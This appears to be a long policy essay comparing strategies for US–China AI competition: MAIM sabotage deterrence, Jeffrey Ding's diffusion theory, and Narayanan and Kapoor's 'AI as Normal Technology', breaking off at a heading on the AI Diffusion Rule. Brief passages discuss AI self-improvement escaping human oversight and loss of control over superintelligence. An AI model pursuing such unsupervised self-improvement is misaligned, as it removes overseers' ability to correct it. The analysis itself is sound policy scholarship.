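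Vague lines work better for power grids than for AI research, though. Everyone can see when a grid has failed, and companies have no ordinary business reason to cause a blackout abroad. AI developers automate a little more of their research every month because it makes commercial sense, so a vague line would leave them unsure how much automation was too much. If Amodei's timeline for automated research is right, the two governments may not have long to work this out.

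Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Inspectors could detect either of these far more easily than they could measure how much of a company's research is automated. But an earlier line would delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop only the most dangerous projects.

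### What sabotage could stop

A damaged project can often recover. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither country could physically strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If developers learn to train models across many scattered sites, there will be even more targets. Strikes also wouldn't eliminate algorithms that hundreds of researchers already know.

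However, the critics are a little too quick to treat delay as failure. If Dan Wang's estimate of the American lead is right, sabotage that delayed American developers by six months would erase most or all of it. The comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that the gap between the two countries is what threatens a rival, so stealing the leader's weights also counts as a kind of maiming. But the leader can sabotage the follower in return, in which case both lose time and the gap may not close.

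It is more doubtful whether the threat of delay would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all then writing for RAND, argued in March 2025 that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If the worst that can happen is losing the programme, a state has little reason not to try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the builder, the project costs 10 and sabotage stops it four times out of five. The attempt would still return 20 on average, twice its cost.

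Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They argue that repeated interference would slow a determined builder and push it towards less risky methods. Defending against interference would use up money and talent, and a state that kept hardening its facilities while refusing to talk would reveal its intentions to its rivals. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the paper's, which describes a standoff in which no state dares to try. Going further and threatening things other than its AI projects would deter a determined builder, but this carries the greatest risk of war.

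### Whether the threat would keep the peace

Under MAD, each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker, so neither gained by going first. Mazarr argues that MAIM does the opposite, making first strikes the normal way to keep order. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference, saying MAIM is more like the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme than like MAD. They ask only that it hold for some years, until states have something more verifiable.

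Iran couldn't retaliate with a nuclear strike, but the United States and China can. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. Lesser retaliation might not deter them, because a country that is losing the race might willingly lose its own data centres if the leader lost better ones. Mueller and his colleagues have compared this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen.

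Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage deters a builder either way. But anonymity makes sabotage less risky for anyone with the skill to attempt it. The United States might also mistakenly retaliate against China for an attack by Russia.

Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. This puts MAIM at odds with the security measures that Aschenbrenner and Amodei recommend. Strong protection for model weights keeps out thieves, including the terrorists whom nonproliferation is meant to stop, but it also removes rivals' options short of a missile attack.

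*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile: V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Here I is the cost of the attack, D the damage from retaliation and π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can respond. If I is 1 and D is 100, a 50 percent chance of success requires a prize of 102, while a 5 percent chance requires one of 1,920. A secure arsenal therefore makes attack pointless for almost any prize. In the model's AGI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. MAIM tries to supply the missing threat earlier, before the AGI project finishes.

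States might also hold back without being threatened. A study described in a RAND newsletter finds that the race could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear of the other although both would be better off slowing down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model and reaches a more hopeful result, that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. For example, if a state valued controlled superintelligence at 100 and a loss of control at −300, building it would be a bad bet whenever the chance of losing control was above one in four, even if the state had no rival. Deterrence would therefore be needed most against states that think the danger is small.

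### How the two governments see it

Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms yet. According to Mazarr, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might even be content for the Americans to reach AGI first, if it expected to steal the results and use them better. In that case, sabotage would damage what China hoped to copy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it.

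That makes the inequality less pressing for now, since a government that doesn't expect a decisive lead will assign a low value to p or D. But beliefs can change faster than technology, and American leaders could help change them. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI would do for its military power, but President Trump did so in his speech to the United Nations.

RAND's critics of MAIM want to make sabotage unattractive rather than accept it as the norm. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay roughly level in AI and make their societies hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI sector and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to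 win the race or slow it down. These plans are much safer than MAIM if AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. The promise not to attack would matter most if one country came close to a decisive lead, but it would also be hardest to keep then.

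## The case that power follows wide adoption

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who testified to the Senate about diffusion capacity, thinks past contests between great powers were gradual, much like the competition Chinese experts expect over AI. He first made the argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and expanded it into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told Kaiser Kuo in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* (2025) that leadership in an industrial revolution is "less about who can create the most brilliant Silicon Valleys" than about how well new technology spreads from there to places like Iowa City.

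The theory tries to explain why one large, advanced economy overtakes another in productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from its workers and capital. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a 2025 ECIPE interview, Ding says he would choose productivity if he could pick only one variable to explain the rise and fall of nations. He cites the historian Paul Kennedy to argue that countries gain economic leadership first and convert it into military and political influence later.

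### Two accounts of how technology lifts a country

Before Ding's, the usual explanation was the *leading-sector* account, which holds that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry early and collecting monopoly profits before rivals catch up. The standard examples are British cotton textiles, German chemicals and Japanese consumer electronics. A government that accepts this account will train elite scientists, spend heavily on research and try to stop its discoveries from leaking abroad.

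Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies matter more than any single industry but take much longer to have an effect. Each industry that adopts one needs its own inventions and working methods to go with it. Factory owners, for example, had to rearrange their buildings to profit from electric motors. The American economy took about four decades to get a broad productivity boost from the dynamo.

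The gains also appear across many industries instead of one or two. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding suggests a rough way to tell the two kinds of technology apart. Advances in AI will change how companies make electric cars, but better electric cars do little for AI.

Because so many industries are involved, no country can keep all the important discoveries to itself. Ding gave the Senate an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge from abroad. The leading economies so have access to much the same breakthroughs, and the country that uses them most thoroughly pulls ahead.

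Ding argues that this depends above all on skills. When the aim is wide adoption, he writes in the book, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". A new general-purpose technology tends to bring a new engineering discipline, as computers brought computer science. The discipline turns what a few experts know into standard procedures that a competent graduate can follow. In AI, such a graduate might adapt an existing model to an insurance company's claims data without ever building a model. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce these people "skill infrastructure".

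He knows that other things slow adoption too, including vested interests and the cost of reorganising a business. But he explains in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that those are hard to measure and vary by industry, so he prefers factors that affect the whole economy. That's a reasonable way to do research, but it means his evidence is much more about skills than about the other bottlenecks.

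### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's first case is Britain's overtaking of the Netherlands and France. If the leading-sector account were right, Britain should have risen quickly, on the profits of cotton and the genius of inventors like James Watt. Ding finds instead that the surge came later, as iron machinery gradually spread through many trades. France also produced many of the period's major inventions. Britain's advantage was its large supply of people who understood applied mechanics, many of whom had learned it at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. Some historians credit Britain's coal, but Ding replies that the Netherlands already had cheap access to coal when iron machinery took off.

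The second case runs from 1870 to 1913. Germany dominated the chemical industry, the most scientific industry of its day, and led the world in making synthetic dyes. The United States sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. On the leading-sector account, Germany should have taken Britain's place, but the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did.

Ding attributes this mainly to machine tools and interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used them to make sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, and the land-grant universities and technical institutes trained many mechanical engineers. Even in chemistry, the Americans gained from applying methods across industries. Schools such as MIT made chemical engineering a separate discipline and taught processes that worked as well for petroleum and food preservation as for dyes. But the United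 States also had a huge home market and plenty of natural resources, which would have helped it however it trained its engineers.

In the third case, Japan was expected to overtake the United States as leader but never did. By the 1980s Japanese companies were winning market share from American ones in consumer electronics and key semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would eventually turn its economic strength into military power, and a poll late in the decade found that more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan reached about 90 percent of the American level of productivity, then stalled in the 1990s.

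Ding's explanation is that computers spread more widely in the United States than in Japan, especially through service industries. Japan's education ministry controlled the software curriculum and concentrated on a few centres of excellence, while American universities could set up the courses they wanted. The United States also attracted many foreign software engineers, whereas Japan let in few.

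Japan dominated new industries but didn't use computers widely, and it didn't overtake the United States. Two of the reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable on the book, think Japan strongly supports the book's theory. The case helps separate the effect of wide adoption from that of dominating new industries, even if countries that dominate new industries also tend to spread technology well.

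David Kang, another contributor, argues that Japan had too few people ever to match the American economy, and that it stagnated largely because it was unwilling to reform. Its economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replies that he measures power by size and efficiency together, and that Japan was a real challenger by that standard. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American figure and its total GDP at 71 percent. China's total GDP is now around 65 percent of the American figure, and its gap in efficiency is wider than Japan's was.

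That answers the point about population but not the one about reform. In the ChinaTalk interview, Ding himself lists fiscal and monetary policy among the reasons Japan stalled. A long slump discourages companies from buying computers and hiring programmers, so Japan's slow computerisation may have been partly a result of its stagnation. Japan's experience still counts against the leading-sector account, since it dominated the leading industries and fell back anyway, but it is weaker evidence that engineering education made the difference.

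### From three cases to many countries

Three cases are few, and the countries in them differed in many ways besides their engineers. The book therefore adds a statistical test that the thesis didn't have. Ding examines whether, across a broad sample of countries, those with stronger software-engineering education also used computers more widely. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who opens the roundtable, says the book's quantitative evidence supports the theory.

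The test covers only half of the argument, the link between skills and adoption. Many small, rich countries have computerised thoroughly without becoming great powers. Ding still relies on the three cases for the link between adoption and leadership.

A study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which Ding cited to the Senate, gives a little support to that second link. It found that measures of how widely information about new technology circulated tracked later changes in productivity better than R&D spending and patenting, the usual measures of innovation. One of the better predictors was the number of books published on a technology.

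The Soviet Union is another example. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on R&D than any other country, and it had launched the first satellite. But its planned economy gave smaller firms little reason to adopt new methods, and it never computerised on a large scale. American analysts who judged the country by its research spending and its scientists overestimated its power.

### The diffusion marathon

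Ding applied the theory to American policy in his September 2025 paper for RAND, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*. He argues that national security officials are preparing for a short race to artificial general intelligence when they should prepare for a long competition, with a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy.

His proposals, which he has also made to Congress and in interviews, are mostly about people. The most important is to increase the supply of average AI engineers by giving community colleges more support. He would fully fund the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, because money for the act's semiconductor factories moved much faster than money for training. He also proposes that universities and companies jointly pay for internships, as some do in Canada, and that the United States stay open to skilled immigrants, including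 Chinese students.

Ding suggests giving ordinary universities and small businesses access to compute, whereas American plans for a national research cloud would mainly have served elite universities. He also mentions vouchers that would pay small companies to learn techniques from frontier firms. In his Senate testimony he recommended applied technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. He also wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995, to give lawmakers more balanced estimates of where China stands.

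Ding also favours some regulation as a way to help AI spread. Accidents held back nuclear power for decades, and he thinks sensible safety rules could prevent the same from happening to AI. He warns against betting on one branch of the technology, as Japan did in the 1980s when it put public money into a "fifth-generation" project built around large mainframes while the world was turning to personal computers.

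He is much less keen on keeping technology away from China. He has criticised American policy as an attempt to build "Fortress America", based on a mistaken belief that leadership comes from monopolising inventions. He accepts tight restrictions in a few areas of military importance. But he worries that controls broad enough to hurt the whole Chinese economy could make China more dangerous, because a rising power whose growth is slowing may turn aggressive. His measurements suggest that China is much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so he sees less need to hold it back.

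Few of these policies have a natural lobby. A chip manufacturer knows exactly what it gains from a factory subsidy, but the thousands of employers who would benefit from better community colleges don't yet know they will need the graduates. Drezner adds that if technology takes decades to shift the balance of power, any politician who starts this work will leave office before it is finished. Ding agrees this is a problem but says solving it is the politicians' job. He thinks they could at least avoid doing damage, for example by not turning away foreign students.

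### Whether AI will spread the old way

Drezner's sharpest criticism is that the theory works only in hindsight, because policymakers can't use it without knowing in advance which technologies are general-purpose. In 2003, for example, an American official said that nanotechnology's potential rose "to near biblical proportions", but few people now talk about it. Ding answers that patents give an early, imperfect indication. Patents citing machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology. AI's breadth is now fairly obvious, so the objection matters less for AI than for future technologies.

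The length of the wait is more open to dispute. Ding dates the AI era from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet far outperformed older methods at recognising images. A wait of four decades, as with electricity, would put the main gains in about 2052. But Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the lag before adoption fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. A 15-year lag starting in 2012 would end in 2027.

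The two dates measure different things, since a country can adopt a technology early and use it very little. Fink and his colleagues found that intensity of use in developing economies was only 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. Ding cites 2015 research showing that new methods were reaching each country's best firms faster, while the gap between those firms and the rest of the country had grown. If that holds for AI, spreading technology beyond the best firms matters even more than it used to.

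When a ChinaTalk interviewer told him in 2023 that software costs almost nothing to copy, Ding conceded that his estimate of several decades might be "a bit outdated". His view has changed only a little since then. In the 2025 ECIPE interview, he still expected no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first. He also dismissed much of the evidence for rapid adoption as flimsy. Klaassen and McDonald cite DeepSeek's spread through Chinese hospitals as a sign of China's progress, but Ding says some hospitals announce such adoption as a publicity stunt.

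Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen suggest in the roundtable that AI might also do the work of adoption itself. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. Someone has to connect the model to the medical records, test it, and change how the staff work. If AI agents can do the connecting and testing, the hospital needs few engineers of its own, and a country with mediocre engineering schools could compensate by running more agents. That would take chips and electricity, so compute would become more important and colleges less so.

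Ding gave his fullest answer in an interview with The New Bazaar. He expects putting AI to use to be messier than this, because people will still have to monitor the systems and organisations will still have to adapt. He doesn't claim to be sure. He says that people close to the frontier companies see reasons to expect a sudden takeoff, while he looks at what happened with similar technologies, and that policy should draw on both perspectives.

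This is a decent argument for expecting slow diffusion, since a hospital can't let software decide who is liable for a wrong letter. It gives less support to Ding's claim about engineers. If managers, regulators and mistrustful doctors cause most of the delay, training more AI engineers won't shorten it much. Ding has accepted that AI may require other skills, such as clear communication and creativity, but his main proposals still concern engineering.

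### Power that does not come from growth

Ding told the Senate that his argument has "less bearing" on military power, prestige and control of supply chains, and that an assessment focused on innovation may be right for those. This is a large concession because Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a military advantage directly, without decades of economic growth first. If Aschenbrenner is right, a country could spread AI more widely than its rivals and still fall behind them militarily.

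Ding replies that armed forces also have to spread technology. An army may be the first to field an advanced system and then take years to get it into most of its units. The argument applies well to drones or logistics software, which thousands of soldiers have to learn to use, but much less to a cyberattack that a small team could launch from one data centre.

The winners in Ding's historical cases also had access to their rivals' discoveries. American chemists could study in Germany and bring home what they learned, so Germany's head start mattered little. Ding thinks the same is true now, and asks ChinaTalk's interviewer how anyone could keep "such a foundational technology locked up". He is probably right about ideas. But a country also needs chips to run AI across its economy, and none of his three cases involves a leader that could cut off its rival's supply of the main hardware.

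## AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws on Ding's work. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper in April 2025. Ding mostly asks which country will gain from AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask how fast AI will change the economy and how governments should guard against its dangers. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they don't mean minor.

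"AI as Normal Technology" uses the word "normal" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes today's AI as a tool that people can control. It predicts that AI will remain one for as far ahead as anyone can usefully plan, and that its largest economic effects will take decades. It also argues that governments should treat AI much as they have treated other powerful technologies, without drastic measures designed for a superintelligence.

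In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restate the core of this thesis as a causal claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that a lot has to happen between the release of a better model and its use. A new model therefore neither supports nor refutes their thesis, whether it is disappointing or impressive.

### Four stages and their speed limits

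The 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's progress from research to economic use into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and organisations then adopt the products. The last stage, wide diffusion, may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law.

Invention slows when researchers crowd around the same ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

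Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. Hospitals have the same problem. Epic, a health-software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already recognized the sepsis.

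Better models aren't automatically reliable enough for companies to use. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, distinguishes two ways an AI agent can be 70 percent accurate. If it always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a company can use it for those. If it might fail at any task 30 percent of the time, the company can't rely on it for anything. Such an agent would complete five tasks in a row only about 17 percent of the time, assuming the failures are independent. Narayanan's team tested models from three frontier companies, released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

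Adoption takes time because people have to learn what a tool is good for. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. Use has grown a lot since then, but a new release is still available to everyone long before most people have changed how they work.

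Institutions change even more slowly, and less predictably. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

### How factories electrified

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), following the economic historian Paul David, says that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards.

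A steam-powered factory ran its machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave machines their own motors and laid out the factory around the flow of production. They then had to find new ways to organise and control the work, by trial and error in one industry after another. Workers now had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people.

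A company that gives one task to an AI agent and changes nothing else is much like a factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout. Narayanan uses the example of software, where engineers decide what to build, write the code, test it, fit it into customers' systems and take responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of that work. If AI makes that third ten times faster and the rest stays the same, the job takes 2/3 + 1/30, or 70 percent, of the time it used to, and output rises by about 43 percent. Even if coding took no time at all, output would rise by only 50 percent.

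Narayanan rejects a Manhattan Project-style national race to artificial general intelligence because he thinks no single capability will release AI's economic value. He thinks existing models could already transform the economy, and will do so over a couple of decades as people make them more reliable, connect them to older systems and revise the rules that prohibit useful applications. If he is right, a country that reaches some milestone six months early gains very little economically.

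The comparison with factory electrification may overstate how long AI will take to spread. Factories had to buy motors and often put up new buildings, whereas a company can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they think it mostly makes diffusion feel faster, because people now have to decide straight away whether to use each new capability. That's plausible, but the history of electricity doesn't show how much of the 40 years went on construction, which AI largely avoids, and how much went on learning to use the technology, which AI still requires.

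### Why misuse is a separate question

Slow diffusion gives no protection against criminals, terrorists or hostile states, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

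"AI as Normal Technology" argues that defenders can often gain the advantage over attackers. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they became standard for defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems and can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. In biology, an attacker who gets advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, and these measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

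Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. The 2025 essay gives the example of phishing, or fraud by email. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, but an email filter can catch the fraud whoever wrote it. Nonproliferation also leaves everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if the restriction fails because someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on it has few other defences.

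Some of the resilience measures in "AI as Normal Technology" make sense in almost any future, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Others, such as encouraging companies to release open-weight models, are a gamble. Open-weight releases help if AI is a normal technology, but the paper acknowledges that they could make a superintelligence harder to control. It recommends proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course would be hard because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

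"AI as Normal Technology" also expresses only mild concern about races between countries. It argues that a country that is careless about AI accidents will mostly hurt itself, which is why states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. However, the 2025 essay doesn't cover military AI, which it says needs its own analysis. This is a large omission for a government comparing its power with a rival's, since Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead is mainly military.

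### How far governments should go

The writer Derek Thompson accepts the economic argument but rejects the one about misuse. He points to average economic growth, low unemployment and rising wages even in jobs that looked vulnerable to AI. But he thinks AI's dangers are unusually hard to foresee, even for its developers, and justify "extraordinary" rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous.

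The 2026 essay is a reply to him. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure more extraordinary the more it relies on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They place American chip controls among the less extraordinary measures. They write that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep a lead, and that reasonable people can disagree about where to draw the line.

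"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chip controls do much less to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Open-weight models and paid online access are at most a few months behind the frontier, so nonproliferation can delay the spread by only a few months. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary paid access to capable ones, and it would need new powers each time the technology improved. The American government once tried something similar with encryption. It controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

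Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is more convincing for running a finished model than for training a frontier model or running millions of copies, both of which take an enormous number of chips. Their argument is therefore a weak objection to Amodei's case for chip controls, which depends on how much AI a rival can build and run, but a much stronger one to the hope that controls will keep a dangerous capability away from terrorists.

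Resilience is also politically difficult. Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, agencies would have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and small businesses would have to improve their defences. The authors admit that the federal government isn't known for doing this well. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies much more easily, and they warn that governments which neglect resilience will end up imposing such restrictions. Some private money has arrived. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*.

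### What the authors have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their view of recursive self-improvement since April 2025, though their view of the economy is almost the same. In the original essay, they gave recursive self-improvement a few sentences and expected automation in AI research to increase gradually. In their September 2025 guide, they said the field was nowhere close to achieving it, and conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

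In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that companies could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory. He said his framework holds "unless and until" something of that kind makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Two months later, he wrote that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without enough human oversight, could upset the balance of control between people and machines. He called it a more important and tractable target for regulation than limits based on compute. In 2025, he and Kapoor had wanted regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, with a few exceptions such as transparency rules for developers. His later position is a concession to the lead-centric side about where the danger might begin, though he still doesn't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

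In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, STABL, to work on both fast-moving technology and slow-moving institutions. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its impact. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions and procedures take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, some predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials take years. STABL would accept that trials take years and then ask how to make drug testing faster. It also plans to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement, partly by giving AI agents open-ended research to do.

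The 2025 essay used bottlenecks mainly to explain why change would be slow, whereas the new organisation wants to remove some of them. That brings its founders closer to Ding's position, and it implies that the speed of diffusion depends partly on policy. A country that reformed its institutions quickly could benefit from AI well before its rivals.

### If AI can do the adapting

The most direct challenge is that AI agents could do the slow work of adoption themselves, an objection Wei and Solingen also raise against Ding. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason why AI couldn't learn every human job, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. Agents might then both follow a company's procedures and rewrite them.

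Narayanan replies that companies will hand over to AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, while people will keep the work that connects those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He also points to limits outside the computer, such as clinical trials that need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. The point about trials is good, but it applies mainly to fields that depend on slow physical or social processes. The point about connecting work is riskier to rely on because it is a forecast of what AI won't learn.

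The 2025 essay also predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance decides so much in these areas that people already perform near the limit of what is possible. They also discount some existing tests of persuasion because the subjects gave up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus donated to charity. The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no particular reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limit isn't biological, because people improve with better data, training and tools. They expect trained teams with fairly simple software to forecast almost as well as the evidence allows. This would be much harder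 to believe if AI working alone clearly beat such teams.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, has AI automating AI research and superintelligence following soon after. In November 2025, authors from both sides signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement says that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. It also says that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

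The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, so a company couldn't build it inside a laboratory. Both sides still want independent audits, more expertise in government and the spread of useful AI through the economy. They also want governments to watch for any company secretly automating its own research.

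Some readers object to the name because the expected change is so large. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes Narayanan to expect a gradual path, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted a contrast with people who treat AI as an exception to history. They also call their central claim "very weak", almost a tautology. If so, it gives governments little reason to reject nonproliferation, and the case for doing so depends almost entirely on the argument about attack and defence.

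### When a few months matter

That argument depends a good deal on how much a delay of a few months helps. When capability is growing fast, even a short delay keeps attackers well behind the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They would use the time to build resilience, because they think the capabilities will spread anyway.

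Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast defenders can act. After a software flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the AI industry's help for defenders, such as OpenAI's cybersecurity grants, important but not enough.

"AI as Normal Technology" lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. Its economic argument implies that these same organisations will adopt new technology slowly. An attacker can use a new model within days, while a hospital has to find the money, test the update and avoid shutting down equipment that patients need. The more accurate the paper is about slow diffusion, the more a delay of a few months helps defenders, and the less certain it is that they will be ready when the delay ends.

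## Strategies that combine the two views

Some strategists accept part of each view. American officials such as David Sacks want AI to be widely used, as Ding does, but they mainly want people in other countries to use American chips, clouds and models. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman think nobody yet knows which view is right, so they want the government to plan for both.

### How foreign customers come to depend on a supplier

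A *technology stack* is the set of chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications that together deliver an AI service. Suppose a bank in Nairobi builds its fraud checks on an American company's cloud. Its programmers learn the company's tools, it stores its records with the company, and its auditors approve the company's security settings. A Chinese supplier then offers the same service for $300,000 a year less. If rewriting the software, moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $2 million, the bank would need almost seven years to recover the cost of switching.

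The effect can spread beyond the bank. Universities teach the tools that local employers use, graduates write more software for those tools, and regulators draft technical standards around products they already know. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht hopes that "flywheel effects" could decide the AI race instead of military conflict. Leicht wants the United States to sell abroad now, while China is still increasing production and its stack is immature.

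IFP, a think tank in Washington, expects cloud services to create more dependence than chip sales do. Customers keep paying for a cloud, and a competitor has to match its hardware, software platform and applications at once. The American operator can also check who its customers are and cut them off. If a foreign buyer owns the chips, a Chinese company can supply the software that runs on them.

Models are probably the easiest part of the AI stack to replace, as Airbnb's use of Qwen suggests. So a country could supply most of the world's AI chips and still lose much of the market for models.

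This strategy needs elements of both views. The supplier has to stay near the frontier, because few customers would tie themselves to mediocre technology, but it gains influence only if people abroad use what it sells.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

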